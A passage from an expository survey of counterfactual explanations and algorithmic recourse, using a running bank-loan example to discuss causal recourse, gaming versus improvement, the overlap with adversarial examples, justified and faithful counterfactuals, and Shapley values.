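Suppose the bank's records show three customers whose incomes rose by 2, 10 and 14 in a year and whose savings rose by 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5, respectively. Moving to an income of 53.3 and savings of 13.3 is 0.7 from the nearest recorded change (with s = 1). Adding 10 to savings while income stays the same is 9.7 from the nearest recorded change.

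Asemota and Hooker tested the measure on hospital records of patients at admission and four hours later. They trained a model to predict acute respiratory failure and used DiCE to produce ten counterfactuals for each of 229 patients with that prediction. When all 1,350 features could change, about half of the counterfactuals altered something immutable, such as the patient's religion, and 74% altered a feature that had not changed for anyone in the records. Fewer than a third of the patients got even one counterfactual made up of changes that had occurred at least once. When only vital signs could change, every counterfactual consisted of such changes, but DiCE found counterfactuals for only 120 patients.

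Asemota and Hooker also used the distance to guide the search, on census data with an income threshold of $50,000. An ordinary search produced valid counterfactuals 93% of the time, but 84% of its counterfactuals changed a feature they counted as immutable, such as nationality or marital status. The guided search never did, but it produced valid counterfactuals only 53% of the time. The census data contain no repeated observations, so Asemota and Hooker simulated them by letting people change careers, gain education and grow older, and the result partly reflects the rules of that simulation.

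The hospital data are real, but they cover only four hours, and the patients chose few if any of the changes recorded in that time. As Asemota and Hooker acknowledge, a recorded change may not have been intentional, and people who follow a recommendation may fare differently from those who changed without one. Repeated observations are therefore good evidence of how a person could change, but weaker evidence of which changes she could cause herself.

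### Advice as an action in a causal model

The methods described so far find a destination and recommend the difference between it and the person's present state. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that this can give bad advice whenever one feature affects another. They describe the world with a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each feature from its causes and from a remainder u that stands for everything else about the person. In the loan example, the equation could be

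savings = income/4 + u.

Working out the effect of an action takes three steps. The first is to infer the person's remainder from her data, and for the applicant u = 10 − 40/4 = 0. The second is to set the feature she acts on to its new value. The third is to recompute all the features that depend on it. If fᵢ is the equation for feature i without the remainder, a feature that she does not act on herself becomes

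x′ᵢ = xᵢ + fᵢ(new values of its causes) − fᵢ(old values).

If the applicant raises her income by r, her savings grow by r/4 and her score by r + 2(r/4) = 1.5r. She needs 20 more points, so raising her income by 13.3 is enough, which brings her income to 53.3 and her savings to 13.3. A method that treats income and savings as independent keeps her savings at 10 and requires an income increase of 20, which is 50% more than she needs.

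Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera give the example of farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual with a higher elevation predicts a better yield. Temperature drops by about 1°C per 100 metres of elevation, so the move may not change the prediction. Karimi and colleagues prove that advice taken directly from a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to work only if the features a person acts on affect no others. Whenever such advice works, the best action in the causal model requires no more effort than following it.

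They compared the two kinds of advice for 50 people from the German Credit data. Advice based on counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than causal advice with logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the advice based on the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years. The causal advice was to wait one year and borrow 800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period by about two months. The reduction in effort depends on a causal diagram the researchers supplied and linear equations they fitted to the data.

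In a causal model, features can also change without being actionable. A person cannot directly change their credit score, but it may rise when their savings do. Actions differ in whether they replace the value a causal equation gives or add to it. Someone who borrows from relatives to increase their bank balance usually keeps saving out of income, so the loan adds to the result of the savings equation.

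### Achievable but unusual

The applicant could instead leave her income alone and save 10 more. In this causal model, income affects savings but not the reverse, so she ends up with an income of 40 and savings of 20, and the bank approves her. She might manage this in a few years by moving back in with her parents.

Her new profile would be very unusual. Under the distribution assumed earlier, which has a standard deviation of 2, savings of 20 are five standard deviations above the mean for her income and about 270,000 times less likely than savings of 10. A density threshold would probably reject this profile, and a decoder that had learned only the usual pattern could not produce it.

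So an action within a person's power can take her off the data manifold, the region where real data lie. Low density means that few people have such a profile, but she can still reach it. The bank has reason to be cautious, because it has seen few customers like this and can't check from experience whether its score is right about them. The formula of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera allows limits on both the action and the resulting profile, but adding a density requirement here would rule out an option the applicant really has. By inference, showing that an edited activation in a language model is unusual would not settle whether some input could produce it.

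### When nobody knows the causal model

The obvious objection is that the bank has no good source for the equation. It knows that customers with higher incomes have higher savings, but family wealth might explain both. In that case a pay rise of 13.3 might add nothing to the applicant's savings, her score would reach only 73.3, and the bank would refuse her again. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera concede that the true causal model is rarely known. They reply that other methods also make causal assumptions, either that features do not affect one another or that people can hold the rest constant without effort. This is a fair reply to those who prefer the simpler methods, but relying on a wrong equation is still just as risky.

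More data will not fully solve the problem. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that if an action affects other features, recourse cannot in general be guaranteed without the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data. A simplified version of the argument fits the loan example. Suppose that among people with an income of 40, half have savings of 10 and half have 6. Among people with an income of 53.3, half have savings of 13.3 and half have 9.3. In one possible world, the better savers at the lower income are also the better savers at the higher one. In another, the groups swap places, perhaps because anxious savers relax when they earn more. Even an experiment that assigned incomes at random would give the same results in both worlds, because each person would be observed at only one of the two incomes. But with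 an income of 53.3, the applicant scores 80 in the first world and 72 in the second.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore aim for advice that will probably work. One of their methods assumes that each feature is an unknown function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. It averages over the many functions that could fit the data and so obtains a range of outcomes for the individual. Their other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who share the features that the action leaves unchanged. Both methods then require

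E[h] ≥ 0.5 + γ · SD[h],

where h is the output of the lender's model after the action, 0.5 is the threshold for approval and γ sets the safety margin.

The same idea applies to the applicant's score. Suppose the share of any extra income she saves has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Raising her income by r then adds 1.5r to her score on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1r. With a margin of two standard deviations, 1.5r − 0.2r must be at least 20, so she should aim for an increase of 15.4. This is more than the 13.3 she would need if the equation were certain, but less than the 20 she would need if her savings did not rise with her income.

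The margin helped a great deal in a simulated loan market with seven variables. With a linear classifier, advice based on a single set of straight-line equations worked for 19% of people, and advice based on a single set of more flexible equations worked for 41%. The first probabilistic method worked for everyone and the second for 94%. The average size of the recommended changes, measured as a percentage of each feature's range, was about 15 for the single-equation methods, 18 for the first probabilistic method and 24 for the second. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues could check these results because they had written the true equations. Both probabilistic methods require a known diagram of which features affect which, and they assume that there are no hidden common causes, so they would not have protected the applicant against the effect of family wealth.

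The problem is still open. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026) write in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* that recovering causal relationships is not always feasible and that researchers have used substitutes such as plausibility. But requiring plausibility would have kept the advice to raise income by 13.3, which fails if family wealth explains the pattern, and removed the advice to save 10 more, which needs no causal link between the two features.

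### Gaming and improvement

Even advice that guarantees approval may not make a loan applicant any better at repaying. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a company that screens programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. Applicants who contribute more in order to be hired become better programmers if contributing builds skill, but if skilled people simply tend to contribute more, the extra work improves only their chances of being hired. Data on past applicants could look the same in either case.

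Let Y be the outcome that the model is meant to predict, such as skill or repayment. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a model f encourages as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

If I(f) is positive, the model encourages improvement. Otherwise, in their terms, it encourages gaming.

Reliably designing models that encourage improvement provably requires solving a causal problem. The proof uses a hypothetical procedure that always finds such a model if one exists, and two related variables A and B, one of which causes the other. The procedure is used to look for a rule that will raise B when people can change only A. If A causes B, such a rule exists (under a mild assumption) and the procedure finds it. If B causes A, changing A cannot affect B, so the procedure reports failure. Its answer therefore reveals which variable is the cause, which observational data alone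 generally cannot settle. Experiments sometimes can, so the proof does not rule out good incentives.

Miller and colleagues show that it isn't always necessary to use only features that cause the outcome, because what people do also depends on how hard each option is. A test score, for instance, is an effect of knowledge, but if cheating is hard enough, the easiest way to raise the score is to study. They also point out that calling something "gaming" usually expresses the operator's view of what is good. Some scholars they cite regard gaming as a legitimate way for people to exercise control over the rules used to judge them.

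Rules about permitted changes do not prevent gaming. In their audit of Give Me Some Credit, Ustun and colleagues treated every feature except age and number of dependents as actionable, so the changes suggested to a 28-year-old included going from no payments 60 to 89 days late to one. Causal recourse has the same weakness if its causal model covers the features but not the outcome. One example is borrowing from relatives, which Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera mention as a way to raise a bank balance. Ustun and colleagues warn that approval can harm a borrower who then defaults, and they suggest showing people only actions that are also likely to improve repayment.

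König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, make improvement the goal of the search. They compared ICR with ordinary counterfactual explanations and with causal recourse that aims only at acceptance. In the three settings where gaming was possible and worthwhile, ICR reliably led to improvement, while both alternatives had improvement rates close to zero. In a hiring example, its recommendations were to get a degree or gain experience, not merely to change a GitHub profile. In a fourth setting, where every feature was a cause of the outcome, acceptance-focused causal recourse also led to improvement.

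Improvement took more effort than gaming. König and colleagues think it may still be better for applicants, partly because those accepted through gaming may be rejected after the model is updated. This argument is less convincing for someone who needs a loan next month, since the applicant does all the extra work and the lender shares in the benefit. If the lender's model relies on poor indicators, it seems hard to justify making the applicant compensate for them.

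Features that predict the outcome well can still be gamed. Galwaduge and Samarabandu present a method for choosing which further information to collect about an applicant, and they expect its choice of more relevant features to leave less room for manipulation. They look for features in the outcome's Markov blanket, which consists of the outcome's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable adds information about the outcome. But the blanket includes effects, such as a GitHub profile that reflects skill, and these are often the features that people can game.

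### When recourse makes decisions less accurate

Recourse can reduce a lender's accuracy even if everyone who follows the advice becomes more likely to repay. If a refused person's chance of repaying a loan is p now and q after following the advice, the refusal was correct with probability 1 − p and the later approval is correct with probability q. Accuracy therefore rises only if q is greater than 1 − p.

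Advice that requires little change often fails this condition, because it takes people only as far as the threshold. Suppose the bank approves applicants whose chance of repaying is at least 50%, and that its estimates are right. If it refuses an applicant with a 30% chance, the refusal has a 70% chance of being correct. If the advice raises her chance of repaying to exactly 50%, the approval has a 50% chance of being correct. If she games the score and her chance of repaying stays at 30%, the approval has a 30% chance of being correct.

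Suppose a bank has a population of 1,000 applicants. It approves 600, of whom 85% repay, and refuses 400, of whom 30% would have repaid. Its decisions are correct for 510 of the approved applicants and 280 of the refused ones, an accuracy of 79%. If all 400 refused applicants act on the advice and improve, accuracy falls to 71%. If they all game the score, it falls to 63%. The numbers are invented, but the condition on p and q follows from the arithmetic and holds for any lender.

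Recourse can also raise accuracy. If the model wrongly refused people who were already more likely than not to repay, then p and q are both above 50% and recourse corrects the mistake. Accuracy would also rise at a stricter bank that requires an 80% chance of repayment, since its refusal of the same applicant has a 70% chance of being correct and its later approval has an 80% chance. A bank with a 50% threshold could get a similar result by advising people to aim well above it, though this would take them more effort.

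Offering recourse may be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy. If the 400 people in the example really improve, 200 repay their loans and 200 default. If they game the score, 120 repay and 280 default. Whether either result is better than refusing all 400 depends on how much a default costs the borrower and the bank, and on how much a loan is worth to someone who can repay it.

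## Counterfactuals that exploit a model's errors

A search for the nearest approved profile relies on the model's actual decisions, including its mistakes. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring rule with a more flexible model trained on past customers. The new model makes almost the same decisions, but through an accident of training it also approves anyone with an income between 45 and 47 and savings between 11 and 12 (in thousands). No past customer falls in that region, and the model would refuse the customers on either side of it, who have incomes of 44 and 48. The refused applicant, with an income of 40 and savings of 10, is now advised to earn 5 more and save 1 more. This profile is 5.1 away from hers, while the nearest approved point under the old rule was 8.9 away. The model would approve her if she followed the advice, and an auditor might be glad to find the region, but nothing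 about repaying loans explains the approval.

Researchers were looking for such points before anyone proposed counterfactual explanations, in order to break image classifiers. One of their attacks, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted class. Wachter and colleagues called the result "a counterfactual by a different name", though they saw two differences. The attacks usually make tiny changes to many pixels, where a good explanation changes a few features, and the altered images seem to lie just outside the space of real images. They thought that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable until researchers could describe that space better. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), a search for an image counterfactual can still produce an adversarial image, because such an image often satisfies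 both validity and proximity.

### When explanations and attacks coincide

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of method give the same answer. They assumed that near the case in question the model's score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists how much each feature adds to the score. They compared the 2017 counterfactual search with DeepFool and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which trades distance against a penalty for failing to change the class. With squared straight-line distance, all three move the case in the same direction:

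x′ = x + t · w.

They differ only in the step t, which is (s − f(x))/(‖w‖² + λ) for the counterfactual search, −f(x)/‖w‖² for DeepFool and c for Carlini–Wagner. Here s is the target score, λ is the weight on distance and c is the weight of the attack's penalty. In the original objective, λ multiplied the other term. The counterfactual search matches DeepFool if the target score is on the decision boundary (s = 0) and λ is negligible. Carlini–Wagner matches the counterfactual search if c equals the search's step.

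Under the bank's old rule, f(x) is the applicant's score minus 80, so f(x) = −20, w = (1, 2) and ‖w‖² = 5. DeepFool takes a step of 4 and arrives at an income of 44 and savings of 18, the same point that the counterfactual search found. (The paper states that the match occurs at λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1). In its own formula, however, that value leaves the applicant with a score of 76, and the match is exact only as λ approaches zero.)

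For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove limits on how far apart the answers can be. For the counterfactual x_CF and the Carlini–Wagner example x_CW, the limit is

‖x_CF − x_CW‖ ≤ ‖ ((s − f(x))/λ) · (I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) − c · I ‖ · ‖w‖,

where I is the identity matrix. The limit for DeepFool has the same form, with −f(x)/‖w‖² in place of c. Roughly speaking, the first factor depends on how far the case's score is from the target, and the second is the steepness of the score. The two answers are therefore most alike for people who only just missed approval.

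A similar result covers methods that search a learned latent space of realistic cases. C-CHVAE has the same objective as the natural adversarial examples (NAE) attack if both use the same encoder and decoder and C-CHVAE holds no features fixed. With the same encoder and decoder, their answers may still differ, but by at most L · (r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the distances the two searches covered in the latent space and L is the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch a distance. This bound is weak because it follows from both searches starting at the same encoded case, so it would hold for any two searches that stay near their starting point.

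The 2021 experiments used the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data. Every pair of answers stayed within the limits, although the limits were loose on Adult, where the scores were steep. Pawelczyk and colleagues also measured how often a counterfactual and an adversarial example almost coincided, and how closely the two methods agreed in ranking the changes to each feature. For neural networks on COMPAS and Adult, this agreement depended more on where the methods searched than on whether they were designed to explain the model or attack it. The average rank correlation was 0.92 to 0.97 between the 2017 search and the two ordinary attacks, which all search the input space, and 0.98 to 1.00 between C-CHVAE and NAE, which both search the latent space. It was only 0.63 to 0.74 between methods that searched different spaces.

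These measures show that the methods find similar points, but not whether those points are errors, which matters more for an explanation.

### What makes an example adversarial

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) separates the two concepts by whether the model must be wrong. It defines a counterfactual as the closest input that receives a different output, and an adversarial example as any input within a chosen distance that receives a different, incorrect output. The same search can produce both, but the concepts differ. If an image classifier never made mistakes, a search starting from a handwritten 3 could still find a similar-looking 9, which is a counterfactual, but it couldn't find an adversarial example.

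Searching for the nearest input with a different label tends to produce explanations for loan data and attacks for images. Realistic images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different classes lie far apart, so the nearest such input is likely to be one where the training data barely constrained the model. Models with a few well-understood features, such as those for loan data, usually extrapolate better, and changing only one or two features often leaves the relations between the others intact.

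Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, draw the line elsewhere. They reject both of the differences that Wachter and colleagues saw. Attackers can often fool an image classifier by changing a single pixel, so a sparse change can still be adversarial. Other adversarial images still work after someone prints and photographs them, so it is odd to call them impossible. For Browne and Swift the two procedures are formally equivalent, and a counterfactual explains something only if the changed features mean something to the person who receives it. Income does, and the redness of one pixel does not. They imagine applying the idea inside a network: an image labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if a neuron that generally responds to hubcaps had had an activation of 0.87 instead of 0.32. In 2020, as they point out, researchers could not reliably find neurons with such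 clear meanings. (Even with a known meaning, an optimised edit might work through pathways that the network does not normally use.)

Meaningful features help people understand a counterfactual, but they do not prevent errors. The bank's pocket, for example, is described entirely in terms of income and savings. Freiesleben describes an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. He also notes that some methods, such as FACE, produce sensible counterfactuals for images without using higher-level concepts. Freiesleben therefore has the better argument about the definition.

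It is harder to apply because someone has to know the correct output for an input that the search invented. People can tell which digit an altered image shows, but nobody can look up whether an applicant with an income of 45 and savings of 11 repaid, since no such applicant exists in the bank's records. Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels are often expensive or unknown and suggests instead treating an example as adversarial if a small change to a causally irrelevant feature flips the decision. This test would flag the pets example but not the pocket, because income and savings do affect repayment.

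### Justified counterfactuals

A test that needs no new labels comes from Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They call a counterfactual e justified if the training data contain a case a that the model classifies correctly and in the same class as e, and if a continuous path leads from a to e without crossing a decision boundary. Formally, there must be a continuous function h with h(0) = a and h(1) = e such that

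f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t between 0 and 1.

The bank's pocket fails this test because it contains no past customers, and every path from it to an approved customer passes through profiles that the model rejects.

Nobody can check every point on every path, so Laugel and colleagues replace the path with a chain of points. Each point must be less than ε from the next, and the model must assign them all to the same class. If ε is too large, the chain can skip over a strip of the other class and connect separate regions.

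Their local risk test uses such chains to look for unjustified counterfactuals around a given case x:

1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly places in the other class, and draw a ball around x that just reaches it.
2. Fill the ball with random points, ask the model to classify them and keep those in the other class. Set ε to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour.
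3. Group the kept points into clusters linked by chains. The cluster that contains the training case is justified.
4. For the remaining clusters, extend the search outwards in shells, each reaching the next-nearest correctly classified training case of the other class. A cluster becomes justified if a chain links it to such a case. It is unjustified if it stops growing first or if the training cases run out.

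The test reports whether any of the points kept in step 2 are unjustified, and what share of them.

Laugel and colleagues illustrate the problem with the half-moons data, an artificial set of two interlocking crescents, one red and one blue. A random forest with only three trees classified 98% of the test cases correctly. Yet they found a small square near one blue case where the forest predicted red, although the square contained no red training cases. HCLS, an existing counterfactual method, returned a point inside that square when applied to the same blue case. The forest could make this error and still score well because test cases rarely fall in so small a region. A search that starts nearby and looks for a change of class is much more likely to find it.

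They then ran the test on four datasets with a random forest of 200 trees, and on one of these also with a support vector machine (SVM), which can draw smooth, curved boundaries. For cases where at least a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified, they checked the answers of three methods. HCLS looks for the most confidently classified point within a distance limit, Growing Spheres looks for the nearest point of another class, and LORE, which they adapted for the purpose, changes as few features as possible. These are the results from 2019:

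| Data and classifier | Cases with any unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average unjustified share | HCLS answers justified | Growing Spheres answers justified | LORE answers justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 7.0% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 16.0% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
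| Boston house prices, SVM | 29% | 6.1% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Recidivism (COMPAS), random forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

Unjustified regions were common, but the methods returned counterfactuals from them less often than the first two columns might suggest. On house prices and recidivism, at least 84% of the counterfactuals were justified, even in the risky cases. Growing Spheres never did better than the other two methods, probably because it stays closest to the original case, while HCLS and LORE may go far enough to get past a small unjustified region. The iris results are hard to reconcile, since with an average share of 0.05%, very few cases could have a share of 25% or more.

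Some models have no unjustified counterfactuals by design. Logistic regression divides the space with a single flat boundary, so a straight line can connect any two points on the same side without crossing it. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training case, has a training case in every region.

But being justified is a weak requirement. Under the bank's old rule, which also has one flat boundary, an applicant with no income and savings of 40 scores 80, and the profile is justified because a straight line through approved profiles links it to a real approved customer. The path must avoid refused profiles, but it can cross regions with no data. This matters more for images, where a path has many more directions in which to get around regions the model classifies differently. Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments in which adversarial examples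 appeared to meet their definition. Their test was also designed for data with few features, because random points cannot fill a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Errors among realistic cases

Requiring plausibility would rule out the profile with no income and the images outside the space of real ones, but not the pocket. The profile with an income of 45 and savings of 11 has almost the highest possible density for its income. Its mean distance to the two nearest customers is 2.1 and its local outlier factor is 1.0, the same as for the profile with an income of 53.3 and savings of 13.3. With the decoder from the earlier example, which sets savings to a quarter of income, C-CHVAE would stop as soon as income reached 45. Only the requirement that a counterfactual be a recorded case excludes the pocket, and even that would fail if the pocket had formed around a past customer whom the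 model wrongly approves. FACE could then send the applicant there, because it checks the model's confidence and not whether the model is right.

For this reason, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, treat closeness to data and connection to data as separate requirements. They trained an SVM on a two-dimensional version of the iris data, using a setting chosen to produce isolated regions, and found that 17.8% of the counterfactuals had no connection to a training case of their class.

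In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) show how the two kinds of error differ. They generated images of letters by shifting, stretching and rotating characters from 1,000 fonts. Because they knew exactly how each image was made, they knew the data manifold and could measure how far an adversarial example had moved from it. The nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so ordinary attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. A plausibility requirement would catch these examples.

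Stutz and colleagues then looked for errors on the manifold itself. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered version x̃ of a case with label y for which

f(x̃) ≠ y, although p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

In these examples, the true label is still the most probable one, but the model gives another. To find them, they encoded an image and searched for the small change to its latent numbers that, after decoding, most increased the classifier's loss on the true label. Such examples were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, but they existed on every dataset. Typical changes removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

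This search is nearly the same as that of REVISE, because when the only outputs are approval and refusal, increasing the loss on "refuse" has the same effect as reducing the loss on "approve". However, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each class, so a decoded 8 remains an 8 and any change in the model's output is an error. REVISE uses one decoder for all cases, so its search may end at someone who is creditworthy or at someone the model wrongly approves. Its distance term favours whichever is closer, and nothing in the formula favours the creditworthy person.

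A plausibility constraint still helps, because it changes which errors a search can reach. When Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training images from 250 to as many as 40,000, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. Ordinary attacks hardly became less successful unless they also trained the model on adversarial examples. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes a model makes on new but realistic cases. A more accurate model should therefore have fewer of them, but not necessarily fewer errors off the manifold. This evidence is strongest for the artificial letters. For photographs of faces, the learned manifold was so rough that most of the supposedly on-manifold examples looked unrealistic.

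### Correcting the model

A better search can only avoid some of a model's errors. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Training* that a method can produce plausible counterfactuals for a model that is also highly vulnerable to adversarial ones. They therefore generate counterfactuals during training. When a search reaches the target class with enough confidence, they train the model to favour real cases of that class over the counterfactual. If no feature has moved by more than a small amount ε at an intermediate point in the search, they treat that point as an adversarial example and train the model to keep the original label.

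They note that this dividing line differs from Freiesleben's because it depends on the size of the change, not on whether the output is wrong. The method needs no new labels, and it would probably close a pocket that lay within ε of a training case. But a small change can also justify a different decision. If an applicant is one point short of the threshold, training the model to refuse her after a small rise in income would teach it a mistake.

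With the search method that worked best, the average distance between counterfactuals and real cases of the target class fell by about 10% on three of four real tabular datasets and did not change significantly on the fourth, Adult. A second measure, which compares the two groups as whole distributions, improved by 25% to 63% on all four. On handwritten digits, the first measure improved by 6%, and the result for the second was too uncertain to interpret. Altmeyer and colleagues also report better resistance to adversarial attacks in all cases.

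When they held some features fixed, the distance needed to change a decision fell by 66% on Give Me Some Credit but rose by 18% on the credit default data and by 35% on the digits. Their explanation for the digits is that small adversarial changes had been enough to flip the ordinary network's decision, while plausible counterfactuals require larger changes. An audit that compares flexible models by how little people must change to win approval could therefore rate a model well only because small changes exploit its errors.

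## Realistic counterfactuals that misdescribe the model

Keeping a search near realistic cases can hide what a model has learned. Suppose the bank trains another model that ignores income. It multiplies savings by six and approves anyone whose result is at least 80. For customers who save exactly a quarter of their income, six times savings equals income plus twice savings, so the new model makes the same decisions about them as the original rule.

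REVISE, which searches through a decoder trained on real cases, would give the refused applicant the same counterfactual under both models. It would raise her income from 40 to 53.3 and her savings from 10 to 13.3 (in thousands). The new model would approve that profile, but she would wrongly conclude that her income had counted against her. The higher income comes from the decoder, which can produce savings of 13.3 only with an income of 53.3. A plain search for the nearest approved point would raise only her savings, to 13.3.

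The faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it reflects what the model has learned and does. The counterfactual with the higher income is valid and plausible, but as an explanation of the new model it is unfaithful. (By inference, a generative model that made edited activations look natural could mislead researchers in the same way.)

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to methods that rely on a second model of the data in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a simple network that recognised more than 90% of handwritten test digits, then used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The 2017 search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A 2021 method that looks for inputs the model classifies with high confidence returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE returned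 a much more convincing 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so validity could not show which best described the network.

### Taking the constraint from the classifier

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from p(x | y⁺), the distribution of real cases in the desired class y⁺. They call it faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution that the model, with its learned parameters θ, associates with that class. Their method, ECCCo, is designed to produce faithful counterfactuals, which are plausible only if the model has learned the distribution of real cases.

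A classifier gives probabilities for classes, not for inputs, so they borrow an idea from energy-based modelling. Before it computes probabilities, a classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The energy of an input is the negative of the target class's logit:

E_θ(x | y⁺) = −logit of y⁺ at x.

The lower the energy, the more strongly the model associates the input with the class. To see what the model takes to be typical, one can start from a random input and repeatedly step towards lower energy while adding a little noise:

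xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2) · ∇E_θ(xⱼ | y⁺) + ε · rⱼ.

Here ∇E_θ is the direction in which energy rises fastest, ε sets the step size and rⱼ is random noise. After 500 such steps, Altmeyer and colleagues treated the result as a sample from the model's own picture of the class. They needed these samples only to evaluate counterfactuals. The search itself simply adds the energy as a penalty and minimises

loss(f(x′), y⁺) + λ₁ · d(x, x′) + λ₂ · E_θ(x′ | y⁺) + λ₃ · Ω(x′).

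The first two terms come from the 2017 search. If the logit for approval in the bank's savings-only model is the score minus 80, energy does not depend on income, so changing income does not affect the third term. But energy falls without limit as savings rise, and only the distance term stops the search from recommending enormous savings. Altmeyer and colleagues found that ECCCo sometimes overshot unless they regularised it properly.

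The last term, Ω, penalises uncertain predictions. It uses conformal prediction, which works with classifiers that nobody designed to estimate their own uncertainty:

1. Set aside some labelled cases for calibration. For each, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label.
2. Choose an error rate, say 10%, and find the threshold that 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new input, keep every label whose score is within the threshold.

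If the threshold is 0.7, for example, a label stays in the set when its probability is at least 0.3. An applicant with a 60% probability of approval keeps both labels, and one with a 90% probability keeps only "approve". Ω grows with the number of labels in the set. ECCCo smooths this count so that the search can reduce it gradually.

Two measures evaluate the result, and lower is better for both. Implausibility is the mean distance from the counterfactual to a sample of real cases in the target class. Unfaithfulness is the mean distance from the counterfactual to the samples generated from the model's energy.

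### What the comparison found

Altmeyer and colleagues used eight datasets: three artificial ones, three tabular ones (Give Me Some Credit, German Credit and California Housing) and two sets of images. Their models included ordinary neural networks and joint energy models, which learn to classify and also to give real cases low energy. They also tested ECCCo+, a variant that searches only along the main directions in which the data vary. These are the 2023 results on California Housing, where each model is an ensemble of several networks:

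| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were equally realistic for both ensembles, so an auditor who checked only realism would see no difference between them. ECCCo's were nearly three times as far from real cases for the ordinary networks as for the joint energy models. Altmeyer and colleagues interpret this as faithfully reflecting how little the ordinary networks had learned about what real cases look like. For the joint energy models, faithfulness and plausibility mostly went together, and REVISE was about as faithful as ECCCo.

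Nearly all the reduction in unfaithfulness on these data came from the energy term. Without it, unfaithfulness returned to about the level of the 2017 search (4.03 and 1.70). Removing the conformal term hardly changed unfaithfulness (3.70 and 1.39), although Altmeyer and colleagues conclude from their wider results that reducing uncertainty also matters. On handwritten digits, the gains in faithfulness were tiny. With a simple network, ECCCo's unfaithfulness was 0.243, against 0.247 for the 2017 search, and its images were less plausible (implausibility of 0.420 against 0.344).

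The measure of unfaithfulness rewards closeness to low-energy samples, and ECCCo lowers energy, so both assume that a model's energies are meaningful. That assumption is doubtful for ordinary classifiers, because their predictions depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit for an input changes the input's energy but not its predicted probabilities. Joint energy training gives this amount a meaning, but ordinary training does not. The implausible counterfactuals for the ordinary networks may therefore partly reflect energies that have no effect on predictions. The measure also needs gradients, so it cannot evaluate explanations of decision trees or random forests.

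### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who use Shapley values, another way of explaining predictions, have had a similar dispute. A feature's Shapley value is its share of the credit for the difference between the model's output in one case and its average output. To calculate it, one reveals the case's features in every possible order and averages how much the expected output changes when that feature is revealed.

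The dispute is about what to assume for the features that are still hidden. If S is the set of revealed features, there are two common ways to compute the expected output v(S):

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_hidden)], or

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_hidden) | X_S = x_S].

Drawing the hidden values from the whole population breaks their correlation with the revealed ones. This can create impossible people, such as a husband who has never married, an example from census data in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019). Drawing the hidden values only from people who share the revealed ones stays on the data manifold.

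Suppose that all the bank's customers save exactly a quarter of their income, and that the average customer has an income of 52, savings of 13 and a score of 78. The applicant's score is 60 under both models, so there are −18 points to divide:

| Model | Correlations | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income plus twice savings | broken | −12 | −6 |
| Six times savings | broken | 0 | −18 |
| Either | kept | −9 | −9 |

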